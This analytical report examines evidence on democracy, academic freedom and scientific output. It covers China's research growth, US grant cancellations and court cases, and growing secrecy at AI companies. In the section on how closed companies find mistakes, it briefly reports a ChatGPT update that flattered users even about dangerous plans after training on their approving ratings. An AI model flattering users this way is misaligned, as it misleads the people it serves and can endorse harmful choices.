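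| Audretsch and colleagues | 157 countries, 1900–2015 | Patents and their citations | Country and year effects, instruments | 41% more patents per standard deviation of academic freedom |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121 countries | National innovation | Test of two indirect routes | Democracy works mainly through free information |
| Whetsell and colleagues | 124 countries, 2007–2017 | Scientific performance | Panel data | Positive effect of democracy, varying with foreign links |
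| Wig and colleagues | 13,000 universities, 1950–2020 | Publications | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Lower output under autocracy |
| *Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries* | Worldwide, 1900 to the present | Research output and major discoveries | Event studies | More research under good institutions, in total and per academic |

Studies of scientific research therefore support the Popper hypothesis more consistently than studies of patents and innovation. Academic freedom applies most directly to university research, while a new product also depends on investors, engineers and customers. A country can do much better at research than at product development, as the Soviet Union did with its strong physics and poor consumer products.

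### Why full democracies now publish a smaller share of papers

Most scientific papers now come from countries that are not fully democratic, which may seem strange if freedom helps research. Ioannidis and Baas (2026), in *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy and freedom of press*, found that full democracies published 66 per cent of the world's papers in 2006 and only 22 per cent in 2024. They counted papers in Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications, and divided each paper among countries according to its authors' affiliations. They classified countries using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores them out of ten and calls those above eight full democracies.

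This fall of 44 percentage points happened partly because China's share of papers rose from 10.6 to 27.0 per cent, and partly because the United States was reclassified as a flawed democracy in 2016. The United States still published 13.1 per cent of the world's papers in 2024, but these no longer counted towards the total for full democracies.

| Source of the fall, counting the United States at its 2024 share | Percentage points |
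|---|---|
| China's larger share of papers | 16.4 |
| Reclassification of the United States | 13.1 |
| Growth in other countries and smaller reclassifications | 14.5 |
| Total | 44.0 |

The fall can reasonably be divided up in other ways. In 2006 the United States published 26.2 per cent of all papers, so reclassifying it then would have removed twice as many percentage points. Ioannidis and Baas say that reclassification (mainly of the United States and France) and faster growth elsewhere contributed almost equally, an estimate that falls between the two calculations.

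In the table, China's entire gain also counts as a loss to full democracies, although China must have taken some of its share from other countries. If we leave China out of the data, the share of full democracies still falls by 44 points, from 74 to 30 per cent. If we also keep the United States in the group, the share falls to 48 per cent. China is the largest single newcomer, but India's output rose almost eightfold between 2006 and 2024, and several authoritarian countries also grew much faster than the established democracies.

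Reclassification also explains why full democracies published 21 per cent fewer papers in 2024 than in 2006. The United States left the group when its score fell below a threshold, but that score does not measure what its scientists were able to do. American output rose by 19 per cent over the period, and if the country had stayed in the group, full democracies would have published 26 per cent more papers.

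Ioannidis and Baas also compared each country's growth in papers with the change in its democracy score, and found almost no correlation (0.02). This is weaker evidence against the Popper hypothesis than it seems, because most countries' scores changed too little over the period to have much effect. Growth rates also favour countries that started with few papers. Indonesia increased its output 67-fold, which no country with an established scientific community could have done. The correlation also does not test whether countries that were free all along did better research than countries that never were.

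Ioannidis and Baas's data still show an advantage for democracies. Full democracies had 6.5 per cent of the world's population in 2024 but published 22 per cent of its papers, though Ioannidis and Baas think wealth may explain this better than civil liberties. Papers from democracies were also more likely to become highly cited. Of every 10,000 papers from 2024 with an author in Australia, 17 had received at least 150 citations by November 2025. The figure was 12 for Britain, 9 for the United States, 6 for China and 3 for Russia.

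These rates are a rough guide to quality. Saudi Arabia's rate was 10 per 10,000, above Japan's 8, and Ioannidis and Baas warn that some authoritarian governments have used aggressive incentives to increase publication. A lower rate also matters less when a country publishes a very large number of papers. Chinese authors contributed to 691 of the 1,710 highly cited papers, and American authors to 654.

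China affects the world total far more than it affects the regression studies. In the study by Audretsch and colleagues, it is one country out of 157 and carries no more weight in a given year than Luxembourg. In the count of papers, it makes up more than a quarter of the total. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things. A regression estimates what usually happens under autocracy, and that estimate could be correct even if one very large autocracy became the world's leading publisher. A government that wants to know whether it can repress its critics and still compete in science will be more interested in that exception than in the average.

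### A narrower range of fields

The evidence that democracies do more research than autocracies is strong, but nobody has reliably separated the effect of politics from the effect of wealth. There is little reason to expect introducing elections to increase patenting within a few years. The 41 per cent estimate for academic freedom is not reliable enough to use as a forecast, because it depends too much on the method and the choice of countries. The finding that autocracies tend to concentrate their research in fewer fields is less affected by these problems.

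*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries* reports that autocracies excel in some areas but explore a narrower range of ideas than democracies. Wig and colleagues found that autocracy harmed the social sciences and humanities most. They also compared fields within the same universities as countries became more autocratic, and again found that some fields suffered more than others. This comparison reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of wealth for those of autocracy, because a poor country or a shrinking budget can explain why a whole university publishes less, but not easily why its sociologists lose more than its chemists.

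Wig and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. A dictator wants the economic and technological benefits of science but fears that universities will help his opponents, and scientists adapt to what he will tolerate. Their finding that science suffered where opposition to the regime was strong supports this explanation. Repression may not be the whole explanation, since a government that wants to industrialise quickly might fund engineering without feeling threatened by historians. That motive would not explain the losses in opposition areas, unless those areas were also losing funding for other reasons.

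International collaboration follows a similar pattern. *Academic Freedom and International Research Collaboration* (Whetsell and Sidorova, 2024) examined papers with authors in more than one country, using data on 166 countries from 1993 to 2022 and controlling for income and population. Countries with more academic freedom formed and kept more strong research links, and countries tended to work with others that had similar levels of freedom. Both effects were weakest in science and technology, stronger in the social sciences and strongest in the arts and humanities.

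They also found that academic freedom mattered less in the most recent decade. In 2022 the United States and China had the most productive partnership in the world, with 85,482 instances of co-authorship, despite the great difference in freedom between them. Scientists in a closed country can evidently work with foreign colleagues on a large scale if both governments allow it.

Counts of patents, or of papers in physics and engineering, would miss most of the harm from a narrower range of research. Some of that harm may be small, because a country can read foreign research in fields it neglects at home. It cannot rely as easily on foreign researchers to study its own society, because they may not get the data or permission they need. Economists and sociologists find out whether a policy is working and who is suffering from it, so a government that neglects their fields could have first-rate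 chemists and still be slow to discover that its policies are failing.

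## China's scientific rise without political freedom

China is the hardest case for the view that science needs freedom. V-Dem's experts gave it a very low score for academic freedom in 2000, and by 2022 it had fallen almost to zero. Over the same years, China became the world's largest producer of scientific papers. It now leads in most of the natural sciences, whereas the Soviet Union excelled in a few fields that its rulers needed.

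### Papers, journals and citations

The Nature Index, which the publisher Springer Nature compiles, counts articles in a limited set of journals that researchers consider the best. Its main measure, Share, divides each article among its authors' institutions, so China gets 0.4 of an article if four of its ten authors work there. China overtook the United States on this measure in 2023. Its Share in 2024 was 32,122, against 22,083 for the United States, and its lead had more than quadrupled in a year, according to a Nature Index article that the Ukrainian institute UkrINTEI reprinted.

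The 2026 edition of the Nature Index covers articles from 2025. It added journals in the applied and social sciences, so its totals cannot be compared with those in earlier editions, but the compilers recalculated the 2024 figures on the new basis. China's output rose by 22.4 per cent in a year and American output by 4.2 per cent (Nature Asia, 2026). Nine of the ten leading institutions were Chinese, and the other was Harvard, in third place (Springer Nature, *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences*, 2026). In chemistry, China had 53 per cent of the world's Share and the United States 15 per cent (EHangzhou, *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength*, 2026).

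Citations give a similar picture, since Ioannidis and Baas found slightly more Chinese than American authorship among the most highly cited papers of 2024.

These figures, like the successes of Soviet physics, contradict the strong version of the claim. They don't settle the weak version, that a dictatorship gets less from the same people and money. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but the United States contributed almost three times as much per head to the Nature Index in 2024. China's spending on research and development also grew from under 1 per cent of national income in 2000 to about 2.7 per cent in 2024, while national income grew enormously. Output would probably have risen a great deal under almost any government that increased research spending this much.

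### The gap in AI models

American companies remain slightly ahead in advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into a single capability score, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Chinese companies also make most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its scale. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. A closed model that Google had released five months earlier scored 153.5. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the gap in months is approximate.

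The size of the gap depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, as of October 2026, for skills in attacking and defending computer systems, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. On another measure, the best Chinese model was 2.7 per cent behind the best American one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

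A democratic China might have trailed by just as many months under the same export controls. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have had to manage with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 but came out nearly six months later.

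### What the party allows and forbids

The Chinese Communist Party has at times interfered with the natural sciences. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, radicals campaigned against Einstein's relativity as bourgeois ideology, and universities stopped normal admissions for about a decade. After Mao Zedong's death, the party restored entrance examinations, sent students abroad and stopped telling physicists what to believe. China was a one-party state throughout, so its scientific recovery did not depend on elections. The recovery did coincide with much greater freedom inside laboratories, but China also became much wealthier in the same period.

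A Chinese chemist today can adopt whatever theory of catalysis fits the evidence. The Communist Party decides which fields get the most money, but it has no doctrine about the results. Many researchers also trained in open countries, and the government has recruited them back with well-funded laboratories, notably through the Thousand Talents Plan, which it started in 2008. The physicist Pan Jianwei, for instance, took his doctorate in Vienna in 1999 and then built a research group in Hefei. His team led the scientific work on the first satellite for experiments in quantum communication, which China launched in 2016.

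China has also had a good deal of pluralism. After 1978, provinces tried different economic policies and competed for investment, and private companies competed with one another. The Oxford economist Frey (2025) notes in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that private and foreign-backed firms still drive China's most dynamic sectors, while state-owned enterprises lag behind. A researcher turned down by one company or city can often approach another, as long as the work does not alarm the Communist Party.

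Historians and political scientists have far less freedom. In 2013 the party instructed officials, in an internal directive known as Document Number Nine, to resist the promotion of constitutional democracy, independent journalism and "historical nihilism", which means questioning the party's account of its own past. Scholars who want to estimate how many people died in the famine after 1958 have limited access to archives and risk their careers, however good their evidence is.

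Public health lies between these extremes, because the party wants good medicine but may not want bad news. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the skill and equipment to sequence the new coronavirus very quickly, and did so in early January 2020, but the health authorities had forbidden laboratories to publish on it without permission. Zhang defied the order by agreeing to let a colleague in Australia post the sequence online on 11 January, and researchers abroad used it to start designing tests and vaccines. On 12 January, the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

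### How repression can encourage innovation

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found a case in which repression seems to have increased innovation, though it is usually expected to reduce it. They studied facial recognition software, which Chinese police use to track suspects and protesters. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms had registered.

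They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more of this technology. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem mostly to have been reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and later hired fewer officers, a larger share of them for desk jobs.

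A booming city might have both more protests and a larger police budget, which would make the link between unrest and police purchases misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether unrest would break out in a particular prefecture. Thunder should have little direct effect on what the police buy. When the researchers used only the variation in unrest predicted by the weather, the effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

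Measuring whether the software reduced protest was harder because the police bought most of it in places where they expected trouble. Comparing places with and without it could therefore have made facial recognition appear to cause unrest. The researchers instead looked at how unrest changed when the weather favoured protest. In prefectures where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought cameras, it had about half the effect. Purchases by hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of the technology rather than local officials' general liking for it. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about a half.

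Finally, the researchers followed the firms that supplied the software. A firm that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers such as shops, and three or four were for governments. These firms also became more likely to start exporting, though the evidence is limited because only about 1 per cent of firms with such contracts exported. Firms without contracts did not appear to suffer.

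Access to police data probably explains part of the increase. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Few private customers could give a developer that much data, and a firm can use what it learns from police data to improve the software it sells to shops.

Any government contract also brings a firm money and connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared police contracts with contracts from other government agencies in equally restless places. Firms with police contracts still produced nearly ten more products than firms with other contracts. When the researchers adjusted for the firm's size and the contract's value, the difference fell to about four and could have been due to chance. When they also used weather to predict the unrest, the difference was still about four but was statistically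 significant. They consider the adjustment too strict because money is one way a contract helps a firm innovate. But if money explains much of the increase, a democratic government could get some of the same benefit by ordering software for hospitals.

The study found that fear of protest made officials eager to buy the software, which in turn made further protest less likely. This is the reverse of what economists generally expect under autocracy, where rulers resist new technology that might weaken them and inventors hold back if a ruler could take their profits. Soviet rocket engineers had a similar customer, but Soviet inventors, unlike Chinese ones, could not found companies and sell their ideas to the public.

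Facial recognition is also unusually easy to test, because software either matches a face or it doesn't. Chinese firms took the top four places in an American government agency's accuracy ranking. An official can reward good work in such a field without understanding it, just as Stalin could tell whether a bomb had exploded. Results from facial recognition are therefore weak evidence about fields where failure is easier to hide.

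Beraja and colleagues do not claim that Chinese innovation comes mainly from repression, or that AI is the main reason for the regime's stability. They counted new products, most of which were improvements rather than fundamental discoveries. They also could not tell whether the demand for facial recognition drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

### Explanations for China's success

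One explanation of China's record is that scientists do not need political freedom if they have training, money and a government that wants results. *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, a 2024 commentary in The Strategist, goes further and argues that authoritarian rule helps AI firms. It points out that the European Union has banned most facial recognition in public places, while companies in the United Arab Emirates have trained models on anonymised hospital records. This advantage is plausible where a government controls the data that developers need. It seems to matter much less for general-purpose language models, where American companies have stayed ahead despite privacy rules and copyright lawsuits.

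China may instead rely on freedom in other countries. Its scientists read foreign journals the day they appear, send students to foreign universities and submit their best work to foreign editors and referees, who can reject a paper without fearing a Chinese ministry. Its AI developers can see which methods have worked for American companies, and can train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. China could therefore get much of the error correction that open institutions provide without allowing them at home.

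Chinese scientists seem to need direct collaboration with Americans less than they once did. The share of China's international papers with an American co-author fell sharply after 2015, although it was still over a quarter in 2022, and Chinese output kept rising. But co-writing papers is only one way to learn from foreign research. The American biochemists whom Iaria and colleagues studied lost all access to German journals, and nothing comparable has happened to China.

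China may also have enough freedom in the fields that matter most for its economy and army. Its record by subject fits this explanation. Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) reported that China ranked first in five of the seven subject areas in the 2026 Nature Index, all in the natural and applied sciences, while the United States led in the health and social sciences. Nine of the ten leading institutions in the social sciences were American. Wig and colleagues found the same weakness in autocracies generally. But the pattern has other possible causes. Many Chinese social scientists write in Chinese for Chinese journals, which an index of leading international journals mostly misses. Censorship is also unlikely to be the main reason for America's lead in the health sciences, since the party has no objection to most medical research and the United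 States has long funded it heavily.

### The argument that the cost will come later

Others accept that China has done well but expect its political system to hold it back eventually. Frey argues that centralised bureaucracies are good at catching up, because planners can copy existing technologies and measure progress against them. In his account, these bureaucracies become obstacles at the frontier, where nobody knows which approach will work, so a country needs many people who can try different ones without permission.

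Frey's main historical example, apart from the Soviet Union, is Japan. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese industrial research went into improving production processes. Many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But the close coordination that helped Japanese companies refine cars and televisions made it hard for new firms to enter, and American start-ups took the lead in software. Japan was a democracy throughout, so the example supports his point about central coordination better than the claim that political freedom drives science. Japan also had a severe financial crash in the early 1990s, which makes it hard to say how much its institutions contributed to the slowdown.

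Frey thinks China is moving towards the same trap. Licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to conglomerates the party considers reliable, and anti-corruption campaigns have made loyalty a condition of survival. Provinces experiment less as officials chase crude targets such as patent counts, which has led to many low-value filings. He describes DeepSeek, the AI company whose models surprised American developers in early 2025, as one of the innovative firms that lack strong political connections. Such firms have little legal protection if the party's priorities change, so they must spend time and money finding allies.

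Some of Frey's evidence about AI is now out of date. He cited language models' scores of about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of reasoning, to argue that breakthroughs would not come from a few large developers making their models bigger. Large developers, which he expected to fall short, have since built models that score far higher on the original version of the test. They improved their methods as well as adding computing power, so he may still be right that scale alone was not enough.

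Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) that China was most inventive in the centuries of division before the Sui dynasty reunified it in 589. Later dynasties used civil-service examinations to recruit talented men into the bureaucracy, and candidates all studied the same texts. In his view, this strengthened the state but left less room for independent thought. Huang thinks the reforms after 1978 succeeded because they combined a strong state with more variety, including private business, foreign research partners and access to Hong Kong's courts and financial markets. He fears that Xi Jinping is sacrificing this variety to political control.

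Counts of ancient inventions depend on which records survived, and a decline that took centuries gives little idea of how soon a modern decline would appear. Huang's account of the reform period is more useful. It implies that China's success came from freedoms the party permitted and can still withdraw.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Total output cannot separate these explanations, since all of them allow it to rise for years. More specific comparisons could.

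| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom is unnecessary | Chinese research stays strong even in fields where the party has tightened its control | Those fields fall behind while others at the same universities keep growing |
| China borrows from open countries | Fields that relied most on American research slow down as contact declines | Chinese researchers stay ahead in fields where foreign laboratories keep their methods secret |
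| China has enough freedom in the fields that count | Chemistry and engineering thrive while history, politics and sensitive health research lag | Chemistry and engineering weaken although their researchers remain free to choose theories and methods |
| The cost comes later | China publishes heavily in established fields but starts few new ones | China regularly opens new fields despite years of central control |

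Researchers could already use Iaria and colleagues' method to test whether China's scientific rise depends on borrowing from abroad, since some Chinese fields cited American research much more than others before collaboration began to decline. If those fields have since grown as fast as the rest, China probably depends less on foreign science than many people think. The study would have to account for American export controls, which hurt fields that need advanced chips regardless of how much they relied on American research.

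In AI, the clearest sign would be a long Chinese lead, because developers who mainly copy can come within a few months of the leaders but can't stay ahead for a year. Either copying or a shortage of chips could explain the gap that Epoch AI measured, so a continued gap would not show which is responsible.

The claim that the harm from central control comes later is the hardest to test, because its supporters can always say that not enough time has passed. Frey gives no date, but his example of Japan suggests a rough limit, since Japan appeared to lead in technology around 1980 and was falling behind in software in the early 1990s. China is already well past catching up in chemistry, where it publishes more than half of the research that the Nature Index counts. If the party keeps its present level of control and Chinese chemists are still opening new areas of research in the late 2030s, it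 will be hard to argue that central control prevents frontier research.

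## The United States since 2025: universities under pressure and closed AI laboratories

China restricts political dissent but lets most of its chemists publish what they find. The United States has recently combined freedom and control differently. Its elected government has used research funding to pressure universities, while its leading AI companies keep much of their research secret even though no censor stops them from publishing.

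### The fall in university autonomy

For the 2026 update of the Academic Freedom Index, country experts scored universities' autonomy from 0 (none) to 4 (complete), counting interference by donors and religious groups as well as by politicians. The United States scored 3.3 in 2019, 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, according to the Volkswagen Foundation. Its score therefore fell by 0.9 points over five years and then by 0.7 points in one year. The average for comparable Western countries hardly changed over the decade, and universities in Hungary, India and Türkiye lost their autonomy more gradually.

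State governments began the decline. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced 93 bills to censor higher education, and 21 became law in 15 states, by PEN America's count. According to Endangered Scholars Worldwide (2026), Oklahoma's governor ordered public universities to phase out tenure, and Texas barred its public universities for a year from sponsoring new foreign staff for one common type of work visa. Federal pressure, however, caused most of the sharp fall in 2025.

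These scores are judgements, mostly by academics. The index publishes an uncertainty range for each country, but American experts who dislike the government may still have scored the country harshly. No count of laws or grants could confirm a fall of exactly 0.7. The decline itself is much less doubtful. Heterodox Academy's *The U.S. Continues Its Fall on the Academic Freedom Index* (2026) calls it "conspicuous", even though the organisation campaigns against political uniformity among professors.

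Scholars at Risk, a network that helps threatened academics, covers 382 attacks on higher education around the world between July 2025 and June 2026 in its report *Free to Think 2026* (2026). At least 40 of them took place in the United States, according to Higher Ed Dive's *US higher ed faces mounting attacks on academic freedom, report warns* (2026). The network had recorded 15 to 20 attacks a year in the United States before 2023, more than 80 in 2024 and more than 40 in the first half of 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unprecedented’ US attacks add to ‘grave threat’ facing global HE* (2025).

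By this count, attacks became less frequent just after autonomy had fallen fastest. But the number of incidents is a poor measure of severity, because one federal order can affect hundreds of universities and still count as a single incident. Universities also did some of the damage themselves. At least 60 instructors faced professional retaliation for comments about the killing of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk, and two Texas university systems restricted what their staff could teach about race and gender.

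### Cancelled grants

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered federal agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "gender ideology" and "environmental justice". Agencies searched grant applications for key words to find such work. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, cancelled a project called "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity", according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). The National Institutes of Health ended a $36 million dementia study for focusing on diversity, although the first Trump administration had required that focus. It restored the money soon after CalMatters reported the cut. Officials relied on ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cut, according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *Trump Rejected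 by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants* (2026).

Polanyi feared that planners would choose worse projects than scientists would. The officials who ran the keyword searches failed at the easier task of identifying what a proposal was about, since anyone who read the leaf proposal could see that it was about ecology.

The White House also proposed cutting science budgets by up to 35 per cent, or about $32 billion. Congress sets the budget, and for 2026 it rejected most of these cuts and gave the National Institutes of Health slightly more than the year before. But the administration had begun paying for more grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new ones. With $10 million, an agency can fund the first year of 20 five-year projects that each cost $500,000 a year, or all five years of only four. The agency saves money in later years, but many researchers will have closed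 their laboratories by then.

### What the courts decided

In June 2025 a federal judge called the termination of hundreds of health grants "void and illegal" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). The Supreme Court then made such cases harder to win. It said that claims for cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles demands for money from the government (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants*). An ordinary judge can order an agency to keep paying while a case continues, which matters because a payment years later cannot bring back a research team that has broken up.

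Researchers at the University of California avoided this obstacle by arguing that the government had punished them for their views, which the First Amendment to the Constitution forbids. Agencies had confirmed in court papers cutting grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express" viewpoints the administration disliked, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* (2026). An appeals court ruled for the researchers in May 2026, and on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal.

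The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not bind courts in other parts of the country. The government had cancelled more than $900 million in grants to the university's researchers between January and July 2025, and lower courts had already restored nearly all of that money. Only about $59 million remained on the grants before the Supreme Court, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

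Harvard University's case involves far more money. A judge ruled in 2025 that the government had illegally retaliated against Harvard for rejecting demands about its governance, and restored more than $2.6 billion in research funding. An appeals court heard the government's challenge on 5 October 2026 but did not rule immediately (KSAT, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, 2026). In a separate case in July, a Massachusetts judge barred the administration from ending billions of dollars in grants on the grounds that its priorities had changed, according to Gillies's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* (2026).

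American researchers could appeal to judges with the power to overrule the government, which Soviet scientists under Stalin could not do. Many of the Americans had their grants back within months. But they had to hire lawyers and wait, and a researcher who expects another legal fight may choose a safer subject next time.

### The government's case and its critics

The government argues that voters elected it to decide how to spend their taxes. "There's no First Amendment right to money," its lawyer told the court in the Harvard case, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The government also says that DEI programmes discriminate by race and sex, and that Harvard tolerated harassment of Jews. The argument about taxes has some force, because every government chooses between fields such as cancer research and particle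 physics, and few people call that censorship.

The appeals court in the California case accepted that a government may choose which programmes to fund, but objected to officials cancelling individual grants within a programme because of the views they saw in them. Polanyi's comparison between science and the law courts made a similar distinction. In Harvard's case, the lower court found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews, and one appeal judge complained that the government had made "no findings" before cutting the funding.

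Some scholars and politicians object that self-governing universities suppress diversity of opinion. They say that professors, who are mostly liberal, set the norms, and that conservatives keep quiet to protect their careers. If they are right, self-government can cause the shared blind spots that make peer review unreliable.

The Academic Freedom Index team replies that autonomy and individual freedom go together, citing a correlation of 0.91 across 179 countries between institutional autonomy and scholars' freedom to research and teach. But this comparison mostly separates countries where the state controls universities from countries where it does not, so it provides little evidence on the critics' question of whether colleagues punish dissent inside a university that the state leaves alone. The critics also have some support from Azoulay and colleagues, who found that eminent biologists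 kept rivals away without any help from the government.

But cancelling grants for their presumed viewpoint is a poor remedy, because it removes opinions without adding any. A government that wanted more diversity of opinion could pay for additional research centres and funding bodies with different outlooks, and leave the existing ones alone.

### Too early to measure discoveries

Effects on discovery will take years to appear in publications, and longer to appear in patents and prizes. American output in the Nature Index still rose in 2025, but most of those articles reported work that began before the cuts.

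The early evidence is about how researchers work rather than what they find. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that policies against DEI and "divisive concepts" are already shaping research. The researchers who commented were most often worried about the future, though a few thought such laws had improved academic freedom. People with strong feelings may have been more willing to comment, and the comments do not measure how much research has changed.

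German history after 1933 suggests that losing people would do more lasting harm than losing money or buildings. Cancelled grants mainly take away money, which a later government can replace. But grants also pay doctoral students and young researchers, who may leave science for good.

The court rulings restored grants to researchers in California, but some researchers elsewhere who lost grants through the same keyword searches did not get theirs back. In ten years, economists could treat this as a natural experiment and compare the two groups.

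### AI companies that publish less

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and competitors built on it immediately. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and described its training data in a 2020 paper. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

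Academics at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the compilers also changed the questions.

AI laboratories still publish their research, but they have become selective about what they share. In May 2024, Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, in *Nature* but did not release the code, so other scientists could not fully check the system. More than a thousand of them signed a letter of protest, and the company released the code for academic use six months later.

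Companies also use models before outsiders can examine them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. By then its staff were using it for programming and customer support. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that capable for several months.

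Political freedom does not explain which AI companies publish their work. In 2025 DeepSeek, a company in one-party China, released a leading reasoning model that anyone could download, then described its training in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. A company that trails its rivals has more to gain from the users and collaborators that openness attracts, and less to lose by revealing its methods.

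### The gap in computing power

Universities would struggle to check even complete papers, because repeating the work takes more computing power than they have. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. In 2024 Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 processors, while Meta planned to own 350,000 by the end of the year.

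Academic freedom does not help much with this problem. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, points out that researchers can be formally free to investigate the most advanced systems and still lack the means. Many accept computing credits from companies they might want to criticise, which can steer them towards subjects that suit those companies. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research, but universities can do this only for work that the companies let them see.

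### How closed companies find their mistakes

An expensive mistake in AI came to light because companies still published their research. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. The formula favoured larger models, and developers built them for the next two years. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their Chinchilla model beat a model four times its size that had used about as much computation.

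In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an outside group, reconstructed the data from a graph in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper and found a fault in one of its three estimates. The precision reported for that estimate would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably carried out fewer than 500. DeepMind had been able to correct OpenAI's formula only because OpenAI had published it, and publishing the correction saved competitors from each having to discover it separately.

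Companies that no longer publish such work can find errors in other ways, such as by having rival internal teams test each other's ideas. But these teams depend on the same managers for computing power, so a manager who backs the wrong method can leave the alternatives with none, like the mistaken planner in Kitcher's model. A company can also merge its research groups, as Google did with its two large AI groups in 2023.

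Staff who change employers spread knowledge that their companies do not publish. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. California makes such moves easier by refusing to enforce most non-compete agreements. But people who leave cannot always criticise their old employer. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised never to disparage the company.

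Customers find some faults quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, even when they described foolish or dangerous plans. Automated tests and user trials had looked good, and the company had overruled a few expert testers who felt that something was wrong. After users complained publicly, OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. But customers had also helped cause the fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on their approving ratings.

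Public rankings have a similar weakness when companies choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, each score contains some random error, and only the highest is published, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

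Outside evaluators can examine some models before release, though companies largely decide what access they get. Together, these checks work best on faults that users notice or that cost money. They are much less effective against a mistaken belief that every company shares, or a danger that appears only inside a company.

### Bell Labs and the science around it

Defenders of corporate research often cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the first practical solar cell in 1954, and Claude Shannon developed information theory there. Bell Labs shows that a private company can do outstanding basic research, but it was far less closed than the AI companies are now. It kept the transistor secret for about six months while it prepared patents, and then its physicists published their results. In 1952 it taught other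 companies how to make transistors, for a fee. AT&T had a telephone monopoly, so it had little to fear from competitors who read its papers.

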